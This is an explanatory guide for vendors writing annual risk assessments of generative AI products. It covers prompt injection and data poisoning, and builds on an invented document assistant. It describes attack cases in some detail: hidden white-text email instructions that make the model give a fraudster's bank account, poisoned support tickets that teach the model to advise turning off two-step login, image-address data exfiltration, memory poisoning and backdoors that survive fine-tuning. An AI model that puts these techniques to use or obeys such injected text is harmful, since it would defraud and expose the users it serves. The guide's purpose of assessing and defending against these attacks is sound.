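# Annual risk assessments for generative AI: prompt injection and data poisoning

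## What an annual generative AI risk assessment is

A generative AI risk assessment is a document in which a company describes what could go wrong with a product that contains a generative model, how likely and serious each failure would be, and what the company has decided to do about it. Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or other content resembling their training data. The vendor, the company that sells the product, is responsible for the assessment even if it did not train the model. Many vendors rent a model from a provider such as OpenAI or Google and know little about how the provider built it.

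These failures go well beyond security. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose publications most assessors in this field cite, described twelve risks in its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). The profile is part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and its risks include confident false statements, leaks of personal data and environmental harm. Information security is the ninth, and under that heading NIST warns that generative AI "itself is vulnerable to attacks like prompt injection or data poisoning". The profile was an early official list to include both attacks, which nearly every vendor's assessment now covers.

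The vendor's security staff usually write the document together with the engineers who built the AI feature. Security staff know how to rate risks, but they need the engineers to tell them which inboxes, folders and datasets feed the model. Without the engineers, they tend to base the assessment on the product's marketing diagram.

Customers read the assessment when they decide whether to buy or renew, though most see only a summary because a full account would include working attacks that could help an attacker. Auditors compare it with the vendor's records to check whether the tests took place and the vendor made the promised fixes. A regulator may ask for it after an incident. The vendor's board reads the shortest version and decides whether to accept the remaining risk, pay to reduce it or withdraw a feature. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte,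 2026), a NIST draft, treats the list of technical risks as an input to a company-wide risk profile, with senior leadership providing oversight and resources. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so any duty to carry out an assessment comes from a contract, a regulator or a statute.

A usable assessment contains at least:

1. a description of the product, with the model's name, version and provider, every source of data that reaches the model and every action it can take;
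2. the threats that the vendor considered, and those it left out, with reasons;
3. the evidence on each threat, such as test results, with the dates and the product version that the testers attacked;
4. a rating of each risk before and after controls;
5. a risk register, the list in which the vendor records each risk with its rating, owner, treatment and review date;
6. the name of the person who accepted the risks that remain.

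Weak assessments usually lack evidence. If a vendor writes "prompt injection: medium, mitigated by guardrails" and stops there, the reader has only the vendor's opinion and can't tell whether anyone tested the product by attacking it.

In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells a document assistant that reads a customer's incoming email, searches the customer's files and answers questions about both. The vendor fine-tuned the model on old support tickets, which means it trained the model further on this narrower set of examples. Outsiders can therefore influence the assistant without access to the vendor's servers, either by sending the customer an email or by filing a support ticket that is later used in training.

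### The vocabulary of risk

Suppose a family keeps a spare key under a flowerpot by the front door. A burglar is the threat, a person or event that could do harm. The key's hiding place is the vulnerability, a weakness the burglar could use. Likelihood is the chance of a burglary in a given period, and impact is how much the family would lose. NIST's Generative AI Profile defines risk as a composite of these last two, an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences.

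The simplest composite multiplies likelihood by loss. With invented figures, a 2% chance each year of a burglary that costs £10,000 gives a risk of £200 a year. This is the inherent risk, which doesn't count any controls. The family then fits an alarm, which halves the likelihood to 1%, and buys a safe for the jewellery, which cuts the loss to £2,000. These controls leave a risk of £20 a year, called the residual risk.

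The alarm and the safe don't remove the vulnerability, since the key is still under the flowerpot. The family would do better to move it. Vendors of generative models often can't remove the vulnerability, for reasons the next few paragraphs give, so they have to rely mostly on controls that detect attacks or limit the damage, as the alarm and the safe do.

The line between inherent and residual risk needs care with generative AI because a model already has some resistance to attack from the provider's training it to refuse certain requests. One vendor may count that training as a control while another treats it as part of the starting point, so their inherent ratings will differ for the same product. Either choice is defensible if the vendor documents it.

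### The two attacks

The best source of definitions is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). NIST published a draft of the next edition (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents, which are models that can act through tools, such as by sending email or editing records, and points to a new index of those attacks. A vendor writing an assessment now should take its definitions from the 2025 edition and, if its product is an agent, check its list of threats against the draft's index.

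Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A product builds the model's input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and often some documents. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits this joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and doesn't need an account on the product. The victim is often an ordinary user. For example, an attacker might send the document assistant's customer an email with a line of white text on a white background that tells the model to give a new bank account number whenever somebody asks about a certain supplier's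 invoices. Jailbreaking is a narrower term for a user's attempt to get round restrictions on what a model will produce, so a vendor that reports only jailbreak tests has not shown that it tested for indirect attacks like this email.

Data poisoning is tampering with the data that developers use to train or fine-tune a model, or with the documents they give it to base its answers on (grounding), so that the model later misbehaves. The attacker may want to spoil the answers to a few chosen questions, or to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning a relatively small portion of the dataset can be enough. They also describe how an outsider could tamper with a provider's training data. Some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some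 of the listed domains and replace their content. The document assistant is easier to poison. An attacker could file dozens of tickets that mention a made-up error code and report that turning off two-step login fixed it. If the vendor fine-tunes on those tickets, the assistant may later give the same advice to any user who types the code.

The distinction between prompt injection and data poisoning is least clear in retrieval, which means looking up documents at the time of a request and placing them in the model's input. An attacker who plants a false document in the customer's files has tampered with data, but no training takes place. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning by the attacker's control of training data, and they classify the poisoning of a document store as indirect prompt injection. Many security teams call it data poisoning, and this wider usage has some merit in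 a risk register because the remedy, checking what enters the store, is much the same as for training data and often falls to the same people. A vendor can use either definition, provided it says which. The danger is that the team testing for injection and the team reviewing training data each assume the other has covered the document store.

Vendors that download a model from somebody else also face a related attack, model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself and then offers it for others to build on. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors planted this way survived later fine-tuning, and other research in which they survived additional safety training. A vendor therefore cannot assume that its own fine-tuning has removed any backdoor from a model of unknown origin.

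### Attacks and the weaknesses behind them

Prompt injection and data poisoning are attacks, although risk registers often list them as vulnerabilities. The vulnerability behind prompt injection is that a model does not reliably separate instructions from data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equally dependable defense. Vassilev and colleagues write that current mitigations "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques". The vulnerability behind data poisoning is that data enters training or retrieval without anyone verifying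 where it came from or whether it has been changed.

Set beside the house, the two attacks on the document assistant look like this.

| | The house | The email | The support tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A burglar | A fraudster who can email the customer | A fraudster who can file tickets |
| Vulnerability | A key in an obvious place | The model does not reliably separate instructions from data | Tickets go into fine-tuning unchecked |
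| Attack | Burglary | Indirect prompt injection | Data poisoning |
| Impact | Stolen goods | The customer pays the wrong account | Users turn off two-step login |
| A possible control | A safe for the jewellery | Staff confirm new bank details by telephone | Staff review tickets before training |

The distinction matters most when a vendor reports a fix. A vendor that blocks one malicious sentence has stopped one attack, but another sentence can still exploit the same weakness. "Resolved" is a plausible entry for the tickets if the vendor really does review them all, but a reader should be suspicious of that entry for prompt injection. The telephone call in the table works even if the model follows the malicious instructions in the email. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers in general take the same approach, assuming that injection will sometimes succeed and limiting what can follow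 from it.

### Why an ordinary security assessment misses both

In an ordinary software assessment, the assessor scans the servers and code libraries for known flaws, checks who can log in to what, and may hire testers to break in. Generative AI needs the same checks because it is also software. An attacker who guesses the password to the training data folder can poison the data without knowing anything about machine learning. But prompt injection and data poisoning show why conventional security practices "may need to adapt or evolve", as NIST cautioned in the Generative AI Profile.

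The email to the document assistant contains no malicious code, only a sentence in English, so a malware scanner finds nothing. The assistant opens files it has permission to open, so the access log looks normal. There is no faulty library version to look up and no patch to install. One harmless response is weak evidence of safety, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Testers have to repeat an attack many times and count how often it succeeds.

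An annual assessment can miss poisoning for other reasons. The tampering may have happened months earlier, at a company the assessor has no right to inspect. A model with a backdoor behaves properly in every test that lacks the trigger, and only the attacker knows the trigger. Nobody can read a model's internal numbers the way a reviewer reads source code. Vassilev and colleagues say that conventional scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a planted weakness in the model requires new methods, and finding poisoned items in a large body of training data may be very difficult.

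MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI, also publishes a framework called *SAFE-AI*. Under this framework, assessors keep their usual process for choosing and checking security controls, and systematically add threats specific to AI, including poisoning and models of unclear origin. For most vendors this approach is a sensible way to begin, since it avoids a second assessment with its own staff and paperwork.

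An assessment that covers the right threats still goes out of date. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that the results may change when someone invents a new attack or the model's capabilities improve. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI and supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. The annual assessment is best read as a record from a particular date that the vendor keeps correcting between editions.

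### Other names a reader will meet

Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs attack a system as an adversary would. It supplies most of the direct evidence on prompt injection but less on data poisoning.

CSF 2.0 is version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes that many companies use to organise their security work. Its six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, and each is divided into categories and subcategories. NIST has issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the framework to AI.

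US federal agencies have been replacing "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" since President Donald Trump signed the White House executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026. The new name can mislead because the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The order's definition, quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, adopts the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. The document assistant is therefore one of the "SI systems" whose security NIST writes about.

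The order applies to websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. A vendor may therefore receive a customer questionnaire about "AI" and answer it from a NIST draft about "SI". Giella reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom, by contrast, ordered the state's agencies to keep the older term.

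Document titles and numbers have changed too. NIST's attack taxonomy was AI 100-2 in its 2025 edition, and the new draft is SP 2400-102. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft to replace the AI Risk Management Framework, which the Generative AI Profile accompanies. Version 2.0 has "SI" in its name where version 1.0 had "AI". A vendor that cites any of these documents should give the number and date as well as the title. It should also use one term throughout its own assessment and note that "SI" in the federal sources means the same systems.

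## Setting the scope and the schedule

The scope of an assessment is the list of features, data sources, suppliers and permissions that the assessors will examine. Mistakes in it affect every later stage, since nobody tests an inbox that isn't on the list. Assessors can build the scope in four steps: listing the AI features, mapping the data's path, marking who controls each part of it, and listing the model's permissions. The document assistant is the example throughout, and all its details and figures are invented.

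### Listing the AI features

Many products contain more AI than the vendor's security staff know about, because product teams run trials and suppliers add AI to components that the vendor bought years earlier. Release notes and interviews will turn up most of the features. The model provider's invoices can reveal others, since calls to a rented model usually cost money, and a search of the code can find models that run on the vendor's own machines. Features that the vendor has switched off also belong on the list of AI features, with the name of whoever can switch them back on. California's state agencies must name any features they plan to disable when they buy generative AI, including incidental ones that arrive with a renewal, on the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), form SIMM 5305-F.

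The document assistant's security team knows of two features, answering questions and drafting replies to email. But the provider's latest invoice shows thousands of calls at six every morning, when hardly anyone is at work. They come from a trial feature that summarises the night's email. This matters for prompt injection because the feature feeds every new message to the model, including those the recipient would have deleted unread.

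### Drawing the path of the data

The next step is a diagram that follows text from the person who writes it to the person or program that acts on the model's output. Auditors may ask for one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) calls for them to check that the vendor has documented how data moves through the product and where it all comes from, including users' prompts and retrieved content. The Alliance is an industry body, and the guidelines accompany its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for AI.

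When a user asks the document assistant a question, the data takes this path:

1. The user types the question.
2. The vendor's server searches an index of the customer's email and files and picks out the most relevant passages.
3. The server joins the system prompt, the question and the passages into a single input.
4. The server sends that input to the model provider, whose computers run the fine-tuned model. The model writes an answer or requests another search.
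5. The server passes the answer through a filter, shows it to the user and saves a copy in a log.

Training data reaches the model more slowly. Anyone who knows the vendor's support address can open a ticket, which support staff answer and close. Twice a year an engineer exports the closed tickets (40,000 in the last batch) and uploads them to the provider, which fine-tunes the model on them. A ticket may not affect an answer until months after it arrives.

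The diagram should cover outputs as carefully as inputs, and it should continue past the assistant's answer to show where the output goes. The output reaches the user's screen, the drafts folder and the log, and it could also reach an outsider. If the screen loads images from web addresses, an injected instruction can make the model write an image address that contains text from a private file. The user's browser will then send that text to the attacker's server when it fetches the image.

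Some connections are unplanned. The customer's staff save email attachments in shared folders, so a stranger's document becomes one of the customer's own files. Users paste the assistant's answers into support tickets, so an answer that an attacker has influenced can end up in the next batch of training data. An engineer can check the diagram by placing a harmless but unusual phrase in an email, another in a file and a third in a ticket, then searching for all three in the logged model inputs and the training export. If a phrase turns up where the diagram has no arrow, the diagram is missing a connection.

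### Marking who controls each part

For each part of the path, the assessor needs to know who can put text or data into it and who decides how it works, and these are often different people.

| Part | Who can put text or data into it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The provider, and the authors of whatever it trained on | Model provider |
| Support tickets | Anyone who can write to the support address | Vendor |
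| System prompt | The vendor's engineers | Vendor |
| Incoming email | Anyone who can email the customer | Customer |
| Files | The customer's staff, and outsiders whose attachments they save | Customer |
| Search index | Everyone who can add to the email or the files | Vendor |
| Drafts folder | The user, and the model through its drafting tool | Customer |

Attackers are most likely to get in where outsiders can write to something that the vendor or the customer controls. In this table, those places are the tickets, the email, the files, and the index that copies from the email and files. The system prompt is a less likely way in because an attacker would first have to break into the vendor's systems or recruit one of its engineers.

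The scope should include parts that the vendor doesn't control. The document assistant's vendor can't inspect its provider's training data, but it can record what it assumes about that data, what evidence the provider supplied and when. The Cloud Security Alliance expects vendors to review their agreements with such suppliers at least once a year, or when something significant changes. The vendor should also record the customer's settings that its ratings depend on, such as who may save documents to the shared folders. Otherwise the vendor and the customer may each assume that the other screens attachments.

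### Listing tools and permissions

A tool is any function the model can call. Each one needs an entry recording what it can read, what it can change, whose permissions it uses and whether a person has to approve the result. The document assistant has three tools: one searches email, one searches files and one saves a draft reply, which a user must choose to send.

Both searches run with the permissions of the user who asked the question, so a junior employee's question can't bring up the payroll. If a vendor had instead given the assistant a single service account with access to every file, which is simpler to build, an instruction hidden in one employee's email could make the assistant open any of them.

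The assessor should take the permissions from the live configuration, because design documents describe what the engineers intended and the live permissions may differ. In the example, the connector between the assistant and the email system has permission to send messages, which a developer requested two years ago for a feature that never shipped. Until the vendor removes that permission, only the vendor's own code stops the assistant from sending email. Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines look for a formal record of each agent's role, permitted actions and interfaces. An assessor who has completed this step already has most of that record.

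### Cutting a public catalogue down to size

With the diagram finished, the vendor can list the threats. Starting from a public catalogue is quicker than starting from scratch, and it helps the vendor avoid missing a whole class of attack. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a short catalogue called *Threats*. It has ten entries specific to generative AI, with prompt injection and data poisoning at the top, and imports thirteen broader ones, such as unauthorised access and tampering with logs. Many vendors also consult the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications.

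Some entries need to be split. FINOS has one entry for both direct and indirect prompt injection, but the document assistant's vendor needs three: injection by a user, through an incoming email and through a saved file. Each has a different attacker and needs different controls.

The remaining entries need less work:

- Data poisoning stays, with the support tickets as the entrance.
- Disclosure of sensitive information stays, because the tickets contain customers' details that the model may have memorised.
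- Tampering with the model becomes a question for the provider.
- Insecure plugins become a job for the ordinary software testers, who can examine the email and file connectors.
- Unintended action by an agent shrinks to one case, a misleading draft that a user sends without reading.
- Unreliable output goes to the team that measures the assistant's accuracy, as far as honest mistakes are concerned.
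- Overreliance becomes part of the impact rating, since a false bank account number does harm only if somebody believes it.
- Lack of explainability is a limit on any investigation rather than an attack, and the vendor records it as one.
- Model version drift, in which an update to a managed model changes its behaviour and undoes earlier safety assumptions, goes into the schedule as a reason to test again.

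Catalogues also differ on where data poisoning ends and prompt injection begins. FINOS includes tampering with "embedding data" under data poisoning. Many search indexes store documents as embeddings, which are lists of numbers, so this definition could cover the planted document that NIST's taxonomy counts as indirect prompt injection. The vendor should list the threat once and name the person who will test it.

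MITRE's ATLAS catalogue suits a later stage of the work. It groups attacks by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at that point, such as gaining access or stealing data, and lists techniques under each. An assessor can use it to trace an attack from beginning to end. For the email with the white text, the trace would run from the fraudster's message, through the index and the model's input, to an employee who pays the wrong account. If the assessor can't complete the trace, either the threat doesn't apply or the diagram is missing an arrow.

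A vendor should cut a threat only when the product has no path for it. Low likelihood is a poor reason at this stage, because it belongs in the rating, where a reader can see it and disagree. The reason should name the fact it depends on. For example, "The assistant can't send email" is a good reason to leave out an attack that spreads by email from one customer to the next, because anyone who later adds a sending tool can see that the threat applies again. The vendor should then look for threats that appear on the diagram but in none of the catalogues. The answers that users paste into tickets are a good candidate, since they depend on how this vendor's customers behave.

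### Which rules require a yearly assessment

Few of the rules that vendors cite set a yearly interval for the risk assessment itself, though vendors often treat the yearly assessment as compulsory. Four come up often: the AI Controls Matrix, ISO/IEC 42001, *Section 500.9* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, and California's form. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for how companies manage AI. Section 500.9 is the risk assessment rule in the cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

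| Rule | Who follows it | Fixed interval | Events that also call for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix, independent audits | Companies that adopt the matrix | At least yearly | Significant changes, emerging risks |
| AI Controls Matrix, risk management programme | Companies that adopt the matrix | None | None specified |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI risk assessment | Companies that adopt the standard | Whatever the company plans | Significant changes, proposed or actual |
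| New York, Section 500.9 | Financial companies under the regulator | At least yearly | A change in business or technology that materially changes cyber risk |
| California, SIMM 5305-F | State agencies | None | Purchase, renewal, in-house development, extra AI features |

Only New York's rule requires companies to update the risk assessment itself at least once a year, and they must review and revise the existing assessment, not write a new one. The rule applies to the financial company's own systems, so it usually affects a software vendor indirectly, when a bank updating its assessment sends the vendor a list of questions.

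The New York State Department of Financial Services has issued several letters on AI and cybersecurity since 2024. An October 2024 letter on cybersecurity risks from AI imposed no new requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter on Cybersecurity* (2024). According to *Part 3*, by the law firm Cooley, the regulator wants companies to consider AI in their risk assessments and warns that each new AI supplier creates new openings for attackers. Two more letters followed in May 2026. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they aren't new rules either, but that companies must consider whether their security programmes are still adequate now that the most advanced models can speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws.

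On 10 September 2026 the regulator issued guidance on the risk assessments themselves. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026) lists the guidance's topics as oversight, methodology, scope, documentation and the use of the results in later policies. The regulator also gave the launch of powerful new AI models as an example of a market development that can require an update, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. Industry letters can't amend a regulation, so the yearly minimum still applies. But a New York bank should now treat more events as reasons to update sooner, including some that happen entirely outside the bank, such as a model launch by a company it has never dealt with.

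The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix calls for independent audits and reviews of policies and suppliers at least annually. It also calls for companies to look for vulnerabilities at least monthly, update their detection tools at least weekly and monitor for data poisoning continuously. A vendor that cites the matrix to justify testing once a year is therefore relying on its least frequent requirements. The matrix's companion document, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), advises vendors to set the frequency of independent assessments by the risk of each system, and to allow for extra ones after a new model deployment, a regulatory update or a security incident.

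ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company choose the interval between risk assessments. Many choose a year because certification auditors normally visit that often, but the standard also allows six months for a risky product and longer for a simple one. A customer should ask what interval the vendor planned and whether the vendor kept to it.

California ties its form to contract renewal, so an agency on a one-year contract fills it in every year, while an agency on a three-year contract may go three years without doing so. Free products also require the form if staff enter state data into them. The agency must submit a new form if it enables more generative AI features than the original described. Agencies also have to state the model and version, but the instruction to submit a new form mentions only added features, at least in the February 2025 edition. If the vendor replaces the model without changing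 the features, that instruction doesn't require the agency to reassess, even though the new model may respond quite differently to an attack.

### For and against a yearly cycle

The best argument for a yearly assessment is that some risks build up without any noticeable event. Permissions accumulate, as the email connector's did, and tickets arrive a few at a time. A poisoning attack succeeds partly because nobody notices it, so a vendor that reassesses only after incidents may never look for one. With a fixed date, someone has to review the whole diagram, including the parts that seem fine.

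An annual schedule also has practical advantages. It fits the yearly cycle of board budgets and customer renewals, and it lets readers compare this year's results with last year's if the vendor keeps some of its tests the same. A fixed date leaves less room for dispute than a purely event-driven schedule, under which someone has to decide whether a change is big enough to require an assessment. That person may be the product manager who wants to release the change.

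But a year is a long time for a generative AI product. Suppose, as an invented example, that the document assistant's vendor changes the model, the tools or the data sources every two months but tests only in January. By March the results describe an outdated version of the product, and customers rely on them for the next ten months. If someone publishes a new attack technique in February, it can also work against the assistant until the following January without the vendor learning of it.

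A yearly deadline can also weaken the assessment, because staff are tempted to copy last year's document and change the year. A reader can sometimes detect the copying because the document names an old model or leaves out a feature shown on the vendor's home page.

### What NIST's proof adds

NIST's announcement of June 2026 appears to give mathematical support to the case against a yearly cycle. The proof is by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who also led the agency's attack taxonomy. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which a journal published in May 2026, he considers a company that sets a policy on which prompts its AI system will block. He models the guardrails that enforce the policy as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. His main theorem is that for any checker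 C, there is a true statement T about the forbidden prompts that C will not accept with any proof (C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every proof p).

The argument resembles an old puzzle about "the smallest whole number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words". The phrase has thirteen words, so it names the number that supposedly nobody can name. Vassilev replaces numbers with prompts and names with computer programs:

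1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a large number n, say a million. Only finitely many programs are a million bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one forbidden prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, therefore, it is true that every program which outputs x is longer than a million bits.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some x. Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and all proofs until the checker returns 1, and then outputs x.
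4. That program would be short. Its instructions have a fixed length, and the number one million takes only about 20 bits to write.
5. A short program would then have output a prompt that no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

Real models accept inputs of limited length, so the set of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second theorem for that case. He also points out that the length limits are now so large that no organisation could test every possible input, a simpler point that is probably more useful to an assessor.

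Vassilev concludes from the theorems that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. In NIST's announcement he says there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". This conclusion goes further than the theorem does. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of the programs that could generate a prompt, but a guardrail doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. A guardrail that refused every prompt would stop every attack, but it would make the product useless. The claim is very plausible for useful guardrails, but the better support for it comes from experience, including research Vassilev cites in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded almost every time.

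An assessor doing a yearly review should therefore not write that a product is immune to prompt injection, however many tests it passed. The same limit would apply to weekly assessments. The proof doesn't involve time, so it can't show whether twelve months between assessments is too long. It also doesn't cover poisoned training data, so a vendor needs separate reasons for how often it checks its tickets.

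The argument for working continuously is economic. NIST recommends constantly red teaming to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find a working prompt, so they have to search, and each update can make them search again. Vassilev says the aim is to make the search cost more than attackers can afford. If a vendor updates only once a year, attackers can spread the cost of one discovery over many months of use.

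NIST criticizes the "one and done" approach to security, but a yearly assessment fits that description only if the vendor does nothing in between. A sensible schedule for the document assistant would treat a year as the longest acceptable gap between full assessments. The vendor could run a fixed set of attacks before each release, add newly published attacks to the set every month, review the tickets before each round of fine-tuning and compare the live permissions with the recorded list every quarter. At the yearly assessment, the vendor would collect those results, go through the whole diagram again and ask the board to renew its acceptance of the remaining risk. A small vendor might manage only the tests before release and the ticket reviews, which would still focus its effort on changes to the product.

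### Changes that should reopen the assessment

The vendor should decide which changes trigger a new assessment before anyone is under pressure to ship such a change. Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines check whether a company has defined "substantial change" for its policy reviews. Their examples are a new AI feature, a link to an outside service and a change in customer data flows. The vendor can use the same definition for its risk assessment. Each trigger also needs an owner who will hear about the change in time. For model updates, this may require a contract that obliges the provider to give notice, or a setting that keeps the product on a named version until the vendor chooses to update.

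Reopening the assessment seldom means repeating all of it. For the document assistant, the triggers and the work they call for could be:

- The provider releases a new version of the model, or changes the current one without renaming it. The vendor repeats all the prompt injection tests, since the old results belong to the old model.
- The vendor fine-tunes the model again or adds a new source of training data. It reviews the new data for poisoning before training and tests the model afterwards.
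- The assistant gains a new source of content, such as web pages or a chat service. The vendor redraws the diagram and tests the new entrance.
- The assistant gains a tool or a wider permission, such as the ability to send email. The vendor goes back over every threat that it cut because the assistant couldn't do this.
- The vendor removes a step in which a person approves the result. It rates again every risk that relied on that person.
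- The vendor rewrites the system prompt or replaces a filter. It runs the fixed set of attacks and goes further only if the results get worse.
- A new kind of customer signs up, such as a hospital whose files hold medical records. The vendor reconsiders the impact ratings, even if the software hasn't changed.
- A supplier changes its ownership, its hosting or its terms on the use of data. The vendor checks the assumptions that it recorded about that supplier.
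- An attack succeeds or nearly succeeds, against the assistant or against another product of similar design. The vendor tries the same attack and any obvious variations.
- Researchers publish a new kind of attack, or a developer launches a model that makes attacks cheaper. The vendor reconsiders the likelihood ratings and adds the new attack to its tests.
- A new law, regulation or contract imposes a duty that the assessment doesn't meet. The vendor revises the scope or the schedule to meet it.

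## Assessing exposure to prompt injection

Once the vendor has a diagram of the data's path, an assessor can work out where an attacker's text could reach the model and how much harm it could do there before testing begins. The testers then know which paths to attack first.

### Why the weakness exists

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. The document assistant's server joins the system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved passages into one sequence of tokens. The model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, adds one to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. Any token in the sequence can influence the answer, and no step separates instructions to follow from material to read.

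A database does have such a step, which is why programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. The database's parser, which interprets commands, never interprets the data. If an attacker types a command into a surname field, the database only searches for a customer whose surname matches that text.

Model providers try to separate instructions from data by putting special tokens around each part of the input and training the model to give the system prompt priority over a document. But these tokens are part of the same sequence as the rest of the input, and the model has only learned from examples to respect them, so the right wording can still get past them. David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that all such measures try to impose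 this distinction on a technology that doesn't have it.

A provider can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users make requests like "do what Maria asks in her email". Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models are useful because they follow instructions written in human language.

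For an assessor, direct and indirect injection differ mainly in whose permissions the attacker can use. A user who types the attack can already open his own files, so he gains little except the system prompt and answers that the vendor wanted to block, unless the model's tools have access that he lacks. A stranger who sends an email has no access at all, but the model that reads it works with the recipient's access. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because one person tricks it into misusing authority it holds for another. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

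### Whether anyone can remove it

David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. The NCSC advises treating it as a residual risk that a company manages through its product's design and operation and can't eliminate by buying a security product. David C also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases.

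OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its own products. Fortune (2025) quotes a company blog post about ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in which OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. But OpenAI also expects that responding quickly to new attacks can keep reducing the harm, according to a passage quoted by Gizmodo. OpenAI has a commercial reason to sound optimistic, so its admission is more persuasive than its expectation of reducing the harm.

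Even if a model is vulnerable to prompt injection, a designer can rule out a particular harm by leaving out something the attack needs. For example, an assistant with no means of sending email can't send one, whatever instructions it reads. An assessor should therefore put at least as much effort into examining the model's permissions as its resistance to attack.

### Finding the dangerous paths

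Willison offers a simple test. An attacker can steal data from a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An assessor can turn the test into a procedure:

1. List every source of text that an outsider could have written or altered.
2. For each source, record what private data the model can see or look up while that text is in its input.
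3. Record what the model can do or send during the same period, through its tools or through its answer.
4. Flag every path that combines all three.

The list of sources is easy to get wrong because some untrusted text is invisible or doesn't look like an outsider's work. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email security company Barracuda found attackers hiding instructions in invisible text and in HTML comments, which mail programs don't display. A model's saved memory can also be a source. United Nations University (2026) describes CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. A web page could make Copilot write an attacker's instructions into its memory of the user, where they survived password changes. Microsoft received a report of the flaw in December 2025 and released a patch on 18 August 2026.

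In the second step, the assessor should count everything the model could look up, even if it is unrelated to the user's question, because the injected text can include instructions to look it up. The third step must cover anything that makes a web request, as well as tools with obvious names like "send email". Willison notes that any such request can carry stolen data out, including one made when an image loads or a user clicks a link.

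Willison designed the test for data theft, so an assessor who uses only this test will miss other attacks. An attacker can delete records using only untrusted text and a tool that deletes them, or deceive a user with untrusted text alone if the user believes the system's answer. The assessment should also list these attacks and the harm each could cause.

### The document assistant, path by path

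In this invented example, the document assistant's engineers confirm that its answer screen loads images from any web address. The trial feature that summarises overnight email reuses the assistant's code, so it can also search email and files and save draft replies, though it needs none of these tools.

| Source of text | Private data within reach | What the model can do or send | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|
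| Incoming email, during a question | All email and files the user can open | Show an image or link, save a draft | Yes |
| Incoming email, in the morning summary | The night's other messages, and anything the tools can find | Show an image or link, save a draft | Yes |
| An attachment that staff saved to a shared folder | All email and files the user can open | Show an image or link, save a draft | Yes |
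| The user's own question | All email and files the user can open | Show an image or link, save a draft | Only if somebody else wrote the question |

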